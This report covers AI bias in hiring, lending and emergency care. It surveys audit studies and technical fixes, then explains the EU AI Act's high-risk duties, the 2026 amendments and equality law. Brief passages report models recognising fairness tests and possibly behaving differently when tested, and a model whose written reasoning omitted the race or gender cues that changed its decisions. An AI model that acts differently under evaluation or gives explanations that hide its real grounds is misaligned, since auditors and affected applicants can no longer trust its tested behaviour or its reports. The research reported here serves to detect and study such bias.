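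Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* after all three companies had released new versions. The companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of these women. The comparison suggests that being named publicly pushed the three companies to act, although some might have improved anyway.

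The best-known case in health care involved a commercial algorithm that selected patients with complex needs to receive extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

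The algorithm predicted future health care costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that such models predicted costs equally well for both groups, so comparing predictions with actual costs would not have revealed a problem. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

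The developer then reproduced the result on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to build an experimental version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%.

### Names on CVs

Most experiments on language models in hiring use paired CVs that differ only in the candidate's name or other signs of identity. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real American entry-level jobs and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone screen. In the table, a positive gap means an advantage for White or male candidates.

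| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Male minus female (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | no clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (no clear gap) | +0.11 (no clear gap) |

GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a net gap of 2.12% of all pairs. The name didn't change the decision in the other 94%. For comparison, a field experiment at 108 large American employers found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names.

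None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence of a reversal between generations depends on one 2023 model.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a gap in favour of men in salaries estimated by AI models. They turned 2,484 anonymised CVs into male and female versions for six ethnic groups and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert in human resources. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as the regular recruiter, the difference was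 $899.

These CVs also differed in how they described the candidates. A man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", while a woman with the same work history was "empathetic" and a "people manager". When Keita and colleagues used identical descriptions for 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions explained the rest. It is debatable whether the part due to descriptions is gender bias, since an employer might value a technical lead more, but women whose CVs follow the stereotype would get lower offers either way.

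The two results are compatible, because a model can select women for interviews more often and still suggest lower pay for them. An employer that uses one model for both tasks needs to test it on both.

Other recent experiments found very little disparity. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests, including one in which Black applicants were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale. The study had only 12 basic profiles in each field. In hiring, it could rule out a ranking penalty of the size found in earlier research, but it could not do so in lending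 or triage.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise found little or no bias based on candidates' names in four models that assessed 210 CVs for 14 jobs. The names included Indian surnames associated with particular castes.

Both studies found that the order of the candidates mattered. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least as large, roughly, as any they measured for a group. This effect is arbitrary rather than discriminatory, but it could create a disparity if an employer lists applicants in the order they applied and one group tends to apply later. Shuffling the list several times and averaging the ranks would largely solve the problem.

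### Why the results differ

Adding realistic detail to a hiring prompt can produce gaps between groups of candidates. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with short prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points in four open models. When they kept that instruction but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap in favour of Black candidates in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the models tested, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

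The pattern was hard to predict. With the culture description from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when models had to reason before answering, and came back when the prompt also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the page's language about diversity, the most obvious possible cause, left the gap about the same. One possible explanation is that a slight preference changes the answer only for borderline candidates, and which candidates are borderline depends on the prompt.

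The wording of a job advert can also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models and found that adverts with "agentic" language, which stresses qualities such as assertiveness, lowered the scores of female candidates. Language that hinted at excluding outsiders lowered the scores of non-White candidates by more. These effects arose mainly because the prompt explicitly stated the candidate's group. Few real CVs do so, so the effects may be smaller in practice.

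Models also often recognise that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what each was for. The models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when four candidates had identical files but different names, and 2% of the time when the candidates also differed in quality. The models ranked the identical candidates equally, but they did the same when candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. A test with identical candidates is weak evidence of how a model would rank a realistic shortlist.

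Comparing a model's decisions is a better way to detect discrimination than reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

### Mortgage applications

In lending, an applicant's neighbourhood can reveal race or ethnicity as much as a name can. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications that American lenders had denied. The first version gave the applicant's real neighbourhood, where Black, Hispanic or Asian residents were concentrated. The second substituted a mostly White neighbourhood with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

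Three of the four models denied the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications when applicants appeared to live in Hispanic neighbourhoods, compared with 34.0% when the same applicants appeared to live in White neighbourhoods.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in its reasons. When it denied both versions of a New York application, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases for the Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% for the White one. An applicant told she has too much debt can pay some of it off or dispute the figure, but "other" gives her nothing specific to fix or dispute. A model tuned for finance cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

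Agarwal and colleagues also tried adding instructions against bias. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

None of the instructions helped every model. A milder instruction to make fair decisions that comply with the law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8 points and made "other" a more common reason for minority neighbourhoods.

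These results probably overstate what a bank would see. The models had no credit scores, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood, and the prompt stated the neighbourhood's minority share. The researchers also used a chat format that the models weren't trained on, which could have made the instructions less effective. Larger commercial models might behave differently, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gap in lending when only the name changed.

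### Emergency care

Experiments in health care show a similar contrast between names and explicit labels. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient descriptions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, and advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Clinical guidelines did not justify these differences. Omar and colleagues stated each patient's group in the text, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the name and found no significant difference in triage.

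The direction of a health-care disparity can also depend on the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients but suggested that women needed less pain medication. A hospital can't combine such results into one fairness score, because extra tests may help one patient and burden another.

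### People who decide with a model's advice

Many employers have a recruiter make the final choice. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased AI recommendation. They gave 528 people online four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Two of the candidates were White, two belonged to one other ethnic group and were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The researchers made up the AI advice so that they could control its bias. These are the results for high-status jobs.

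| Simulated advice | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

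Participants had no clear preference without advice but followed it closely in both directions. Even those who thought the advice was poor followed it to some extent. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants about 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

The participants weren't necessarily recruiters, and they could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate because the four serious candidates were equally good. Recruiters who know the job and have more time may resist the advice more. On a real recruitment platform, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than AI matching alone, and that more deliberation led to fairer lists. It is therefore sensible for recruiters to form their own view before they see the tool's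 ranking, though neither study tested this.

### Better data and better targets

The most satisfying remedy is to fix the cause of the disparity. More data from group B can make up for a small sample, but it won't help if the algorithm is predicting the wrong thing. In the health-care case, the developer had to change what the algorithm predicted.

Finding a bad prediction target doesn't always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method that compares how well a model can learn to predict each possible target for each group. In the health-care case, it needed data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to help identify a less biased target than total cost.

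Removing an input can also help when no better target is available. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that an input can improve predictions of the recorded outcome but worsen predictions of the true one. Suppose supervisors give higher ratings to graduates of their own university, who are slightly worse at the job than colleagues with otherwise similar CVs. Including the university as an input would make a hiring tool better at predicting ratings but worse at predicting performance.

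### Changes to the model

A developer can also penalise disparity during training. The model then learns to minimise a combined quantity:

prediction error + λ × |selection rate in group A − selection rate in group B|

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. A higher λ puts more weight on narrowing the gap, even if the model makes more errors. The developer needs to know people's groups during training, but the finished model can apply the same rule to everyone without that information. The penalty only controls the measure in the formula, so a model with equal selection rates may still have unequal error rates. Results on new applicants can also differ from those in training.

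For language models, Karvonen and Marks tried editing the internal calculations instead. They compared the models' internal activity (long lists of numbers) on texts about people of different races or genders, and found the direction in which the two sets of numbers differed. While the model read a CV, they moved its activity along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

new activity = old activity − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

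The method typically reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, which removing names would have left in place. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two others. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a closed model can't use it. The experiments covered only two racial groups and two genders.

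### Changed thresholds

Changing the cut-off score is simpler because it doesn't require changing the model. In the invented test, the hiring tool advanced 152 of 400 people in group B. Suppose the provider lowers the cut-off for that group so that 8 more people pass, 3 of whom are qualified.

| Measure | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People advanced | 300 of 600 | 152 of 400 | 160 of 400 |
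| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 40% |
| Impact ratio | – | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 82.5% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 21.8% |
| Precision | 80% | 63.2% | 61.9% |

The tool now reaches the four-fifths threshold but makes 2 fewer correct decisions per 1,000, since it gains 3 and loses 5. Its error rates are no longer equal across the groups, and its precision in group B has fallen further behind. The remaining gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates is still statistically significant (z = 3.1), so there is still evidence of a disparity even though the provider has satisfied the four-fifths rule of thumb.

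The provider could get the same ratio by advancing 15 fewer people from group A, but this would help nobody in group B. Lowering the cut-off for everyone might not raise the ratio enough. If 12 more people from group A advanced along with the 8 from group B, the ratio would be only 0.77.

Using a separate cut-off for each group is legally risky. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer could argue that a CV ranker isn't a "test", but relying on that would be risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a promotion exam because few minority candidates had done well. The court said the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. It allowed employers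 to consider, before they give a test, how to design it fairly for all groups.

EU law permits some positive action, but the Court of Justice held in *Kalanke* (1995) that employers may not give equally qualified women automatic priority. It later accepted a preference that allowed employers to assess each candidate individually. A fixed bonus for everyone in group B looks much more like the automatic priority rejected in *Kalanke*.

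### A search among equally accurate models

Two models can make the same number of errors but about different people. Suppose the provider trains another version of the hiring tool that applies one rule and one cut-off to everyone and treats group A exactly as before. In group B, it advances 102 qualified and 62 unqualified people, compared with 96 and 56 for the original. It still gets 320 of the group's 400 decisions right, but the disparity shrinks because the group's selection rate rises to 41%, which raises the impact ratio to 0.82.

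American lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains that even if an employer justifies a practice that has a disparate impact, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the same business need with less disparate impact and that the employer could have found without undue hardship.

The claimant will struggle to find a less discriminatory algorithm because the simplest searches require the trained model or much of its training data, both of which the developer has. By late 2024, several federal and state regulators had told firms to search for such alternatives during development, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability, so firms are now under less pressure to search.

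Firms complain that such a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be a little fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as a stopping problem, in which a firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity justifies the cost. If 50 new versions have improved the impact ratio by only 0.01, for example, the firm has a reasonable case for stopping. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes starting with a cheaper comparison of different types of model before searching among many versions of one type.

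The provider must check the winner on new applicants, since the best of many versions usually owes part of its result to luck.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Whether reducing a disparity lowers accuracy depends on how good the model was to begin with. For a given set of data and methods, there is a limit beyond which reducing the disparity means losing accuracy. A model that falls short of this limit can improve on both. The health-care algorithm did, because a better target made it fairer to Black patients and better at finding sick patients.

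Greater accuracy doesn't reliably make a system fairer, however. Gao and colleagues cite research on American credit markets by Fuster and others, who found that machine learning predicted defaults better but widened disparities between racial groups, because some groups benefited more than others.

The loss of accuracy can also grow as the hiring tool selects more people from group B. With the first 8 extra people, the tool makes 2 fewer correct decisions. Equal selection rates would require 48 extra people, and if only 10 of them were qualified, the tool would make 28 fewer correct decisions and its accuracy would fall from 80% to 77.2%.

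These calculations assume that the records of who is qualified are accurate. Suppose biased supervisors had underrated 2 of the first 8 people, so that 5 were qualified, not 3. The test would still show 2 fewer correct decisions, when the tool had actually made 2 more. A developer should therefore check how accurate the records are before rejecting a correction because it lowers measured accuracy.

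### Do corrections last?

A correction fitted to one pool of applicants may not work for the next. If group A's selection rate rose to 54% next year because its applicants had more experience, while group B's stayed at 40%, the impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.74 with no change to the tool. Correcting the target should last longer than adjusting a cut-off, because it doesn't depend on a particular mix of applicants, but long-term evidence is scarce.

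A system can also handle new data well and still be biased. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models for emergency triage were more robust to changes in the data than conventional machine learning. When they examined the models for bias by sex and race, they found it to be pervasive, as their title indicates.

Replacing the model can reverse the disparity. Suppose a provider had added points to CVs with Black-sounding names to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias towards White ones. If it then switched to GPT-4o-mini, which slightly favoured Black names in Gao and colleagues' test, the same correction would make the disparity worse. Instructions in the prompt are no safer, since a company description easily undid them. The provider should therefore repeat the paired test whenever the model, the prompt or the type of job changes.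 This takes fairly little effort, because a paired test doesn't require finding out which applicants were really qualified.

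## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against limits chosen in advance, check its data for bias, tell customers how accurate it is and keep monitoring it after sale. Deployers have fewer duties. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The Act sets no maximum error rate or maximum gap between groups. The EU's equality directives already forbid employers to discriminate, whether or not they use AI.

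### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 provides two routes to high-risk status. The first covers AI that is a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo an outside assessment before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows how legislators narrowed this route in July. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An AI that sets the dose in an infusion pump would qualify, while one that dims the pump's screen at night presumably would not. Machinery is now exempt from most of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery regulation.

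The second way a system can be classed as high-risk is by having a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it performs one of four minor kinds of task and therefore poses no significant risk.

| Exempt task | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Converting CVs into one file format |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Correcting the grammar in a recruiter's interview notes |
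| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result | Flagging that a recruiter has begun to reject the kind of candidate she used to accept |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating CVs before a recruiter reads them |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. The hiring tool does this to every applicant, so it is high-risk no matter how little attention the recruiter pays to its output.

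A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before sale and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the final amendments kept it in a simpler form.

The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The Commission published a draft in May and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, took comments until 23 July. No final version had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

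The draft is most useful on general-purpose products. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot for "every task in your office". The European Commission would treat the chatbot as high-risk unless the company's documents consistently exclude high-risk uses. A clause in the terms of service forbidding its use for recruitment would not be enough if the sales page showed it ranking CVs.

If the company clearly rules out using its chatbot for recruitment and an employer turns it into a CV ranker anyway, Article 25 can make the employer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original company then doesn't have to hand over its documentation, so the employer would have to demonstrate the accuracy of a model it can't examine.

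### Testing against limits chosen in advance

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using a tool built for office jobs to choose nurses. It must then reduce these risks through better design where technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and in practice the provider makes that judgement first.

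The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose, which is the closest the Act comes to setting a pass mark.

The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", and whether a tool passes can depend on how the term is read. Suppose the provider of the hiring tool commits to a gap in selection rates of no more than 15 percentage points. The measured gap is 12 points, but with groups of 600 and 400 applicants, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18. The tool passes if the limit applies to the measured gap, but fails if the provider has to be 95% confident that the true gap is below 15. The second reading fits the word "probabilistic" better, but a provider could defend either.

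Article 9 also does not require the provider to use selection rates. The provider could instead limit the difference in true positive rates, which are equal in the two groups.

### Data and the search for bias

The Act addresses discrimination mainly through risk management and through Article 10, on data. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for harmful biases and take appropriate measures against any they find. The Act contains no general rule that a high-risk system must produce equal results.

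The provider must also address its assumptions about what the data measure, which could be the most valuable duty in the article. If the hiring tool learned who is "qualified" from supervisors' ratings, the provider has to consider whether those ratings reflect ability, which comparing error rates can't reveal.

The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and as complete as possible. They must also suit the place and setting in which customers will use the system, so a provider that trained its tool on American CVs would need to adapt its data before selling the tool in Portugal.

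A test set that is representative of the population can include too few people from a small group to measure accuracy for that group precisely. Suppose group B makes up 3% of applicants nationally. A test set of 1,000 people that mirrored the population would include 30 of them, and a measured accuracy of 80% for the group would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The invented test set has 400 people from group B, which reduces the margin to about 4 points but means the set no longer mirrors the population. Article 10 allows providers to meet the criteria with a combination of data sets. A provider can therefore estimate overall accuracy on one set that mirrors the population and look for bias in another with extra people from small groups.

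A provider that builds its tool on another company's language model usually can't inspect that model's training data. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A small recruitment software firm may still have trouble getting a large AI company to agree to everything it needs.

### Accuracy, robustness and what customers learn

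Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The consistency requirement is the Act's nearest equivalent to reliability. The provider must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. There is no official list of metrics, because the Commission's role is only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

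Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe circumstances that could lower the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", to report its performance for specific groups. For the hiring tool, useful instructions would give its precision, 80% in group A and 63% in group B, and state that nobody has tested it on senior posts. A provider with unfavourable figures might argue that reporting results by group is not appropriate, though that would be hard to justify for a CV ranker. The instructions go to the employer, and Article 13 gives applicants no right to see them.

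Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs skew the data it later learns from. For example, group B makes up 40% of the hiring tool's applicants but only 34% of those it advances. If the tool keeps learning only from people who reached an interview, group B will make up a smaller share of its new training data than of its applicants. The tool's errors about group B may then grow, and it may advance even fewer of them. Training the tool on the random sample of rejected applicants suggested earlier for monitoring could also help.

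### What the employer has to do

Article 26 sets out the employer's duties as a deployer. The employer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer that uses the tool on its own staff, for instance to choose whom to promote, must first inform them and their representatives.

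The overseers need the authority to disregard the tool's output. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that awareness may not be enough.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, how it could harm them, how staff will oversee it, and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the authority.

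This duty falls on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city council would have to carry out the assessment before using the hiring tool, but a supermarket chain generally would not, even if it rejected far more people. The supermarket may still need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's general data-protection law. The two assessments overlap, and the 2026 amendments let deployers cross-refer between them.

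### Monitoring and incidents

Once a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Much of this data would have to come from deployers, who must monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. The Act does not specify how often deployers should send data or which figures to include. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

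Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool would count. But discrimination is much harder to recognise than a death. If an employer reports that its impact ratio has fallen to 0.60, the provider knows there is a disparity but may not know whether the employer can justify it. Waiting for a court ruling would delay the provider's report by years, but reporting every disparity would overwhelm the authorities with reports. The Commission's guidance on reporting was due in August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's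 central bank, still lists it as a draft.

### Words that leave the level open

Most of the Act's requirements for reliability and non-discrimination depend on an adjective or a qualifying phrase. The table below lists the main ones.

| Wording | Article | What the hiring tool's provider still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | 9 | Whether rejecting 84 qualified people per 1,000 applicants is tolerable |
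| Thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose" | 9 | Whether to allow a gap of 5 points, 15 points or more |
| "Sufficiently representative" data | 10 | How many people from group B the data need |
| Group performance "when appropriate" | 13 | Which groups to report |
| "Appropriate" accuracy | 15 | Whether 80% is good enough |
| "As resilient as possible" | 15 | How much to spend on handling unreadable CVs |

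The NIST framework leaves similar choices to the organisation, but under the Act an authority can reject what the provider chooses. A provider that wrote "15 points" without giving a reason would find it hard to defend that figure, although the authority would have no official figure to compare it with. Harmonised standards should eventually narrow some of these choices.

A careless company can claim that its results were "appropriate". This seems worse than a careful company being unsure whether it has done enough, because the careful company will at least have evidence to show.

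### New dates and systems already on sale

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to start. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
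|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the regulation's recitals, the European Union blamed the slow creation of national authorities as well as the late standards.

Systems that are already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A recital extends this exemption to every unit of the same type and model, as long as at least one was lawfully on sale or in use before the deadline. If the provider of the hiring tool sold its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling identical copies to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

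This rule gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Retraining the hiring tool to reduce its errors in group B might count as a significant design change and trigger all the duties, while letting its performance drift would not. Commercial pressure may limit the problem, since few customers want recruitment software that never improves. But an employer that buys a tool in 2028 should still ask when its model first went on sale.

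### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare ethnic groups, a tester needs data on people's ethnicity. EU law classes this as special-category data and generally forbids its use without a specific exception. Sex and age are not special-category data, so a provider can compare groups by either one under the ordinary data-protection rules.

The original Act created an exception for bias detection and correction, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The exception already applies, so that providers can prepare for the later duties. Anyone who uses it must meet six conditions.

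| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The provider must explain why, for example, a test with invented CVs is not enough |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Codes replace names, and the provider can't use the data for marketing |
| Strict, documented control of access | Recruiters can't look up an applicant's ethnic origin |
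| No transfer to other parties or access by them | The employer can't send the provider a list of applicants by ethnic origin |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | Next year's test may need new data |
| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | The provider adds them to its data-protection records |

The ban on transfers may cause the most trouble, because the employer has the applicants and the provider has the model. The employer could run the comparison itself and send only group totals, although totals for very small groups can identify individuals. On a strict reading, the ban also prevents an outside auditor from seeing the individual records.

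Guessing people's ethnic origin from their surnames probably doesn't avoid these conditions. In a 2022 case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic receives the same protection as information that reveals it directly.

People disagree about how wide this exception should be. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius set out both sides in *Using Sensitive Data to Prevent Discrimination by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Without sensitive data, organisations may be unable to discover that they are discriminating. But collecting it intrudes on privacy, hackers can steal it, and organisations can misuse the exception to gather data for other purposes.

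The Commission's proposal would have replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary". In a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's two main data-protection bodies, asked the legislators to restore the stricter test and to limit the wider exception to cases in which bias could cause sufficiently serious harm.

The final text largely follows this advice. The requirement that processing be strictly necessary applies to everyone, and the extension covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The extension is still broad, because almost any biased hiring or lending system could harm a fundamental right.

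Article 4a only gives deployers a permission. It states that extending this permission to them creates no obligation to look for bias, so an employer can decline to collect ethnic data without breaching the article. The employer could still be liable under equality law, which doesn't require intent.

### Equality law already applies

EU equality law consists mainly of directives that member states have turned into national law. In employment, they cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Outside work, they cover fewer of these grounds. They forbid a bank to refuse a loan because of ethnic origin or sex, but not because of religion, although national law may forbid that too.

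An employer can defend direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement. Indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", is easier to defend because the employer can justify the rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

A hiring tool that took points off applicants for being women would discriminate directly. The law is less clear when a tool uses a proxy for sex. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be refused for that reason. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that more algorithmic bias is direct than lawyers have assumed. A tool that marked down CVs mentioning a women's football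 team would be a good candidate for direct discrimination. The classification matters because direct discrimination is much harder to defend.

Suppose the 12-point gap in the hiring tool's selection rates may be indirect discrimination. The employer's aim of finding capable staff efficiently is legitimate. To show that the tool is appropriate, the employer needs evidence that its scores predict job performance. Necessity is the hardest to show. The alternative version described earlier made just as many correct decisions with an impact ratio of 0.82 instead of 0.76. If the employer could have used that version at similar cost, it would struggle to explain why it needed the original.

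The applicant only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. Those facts are difficult to get for someone who has seen only her own rejection. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or on what grounds, but that a complete refusal to disclose information can help to establish the presumption. In *Danfoss* (1989), it held that when a pay system is wholly opaque and a worker shows that women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. Both cases predate modern AI, but their reasoning would also fit a ranking tool that nobody at the company can explain.

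The AI Act's paperwork will be useful here, mostly to the employer. The employer can use the provider's test results in its defence, but complying with the Act is not a defence in itself.

### Facebook's job adverts

Two decisions in 2025 applied equality law to an algorithm that distributes job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness had placed adverts for real vacancies on Facebook without specifying a gender, and let Facebook's system choose who would see them. In the Netherlands, more than 90% of the people shown an advert for a receptionist were women, and more than 90% of those shown one for a mechanic were men.

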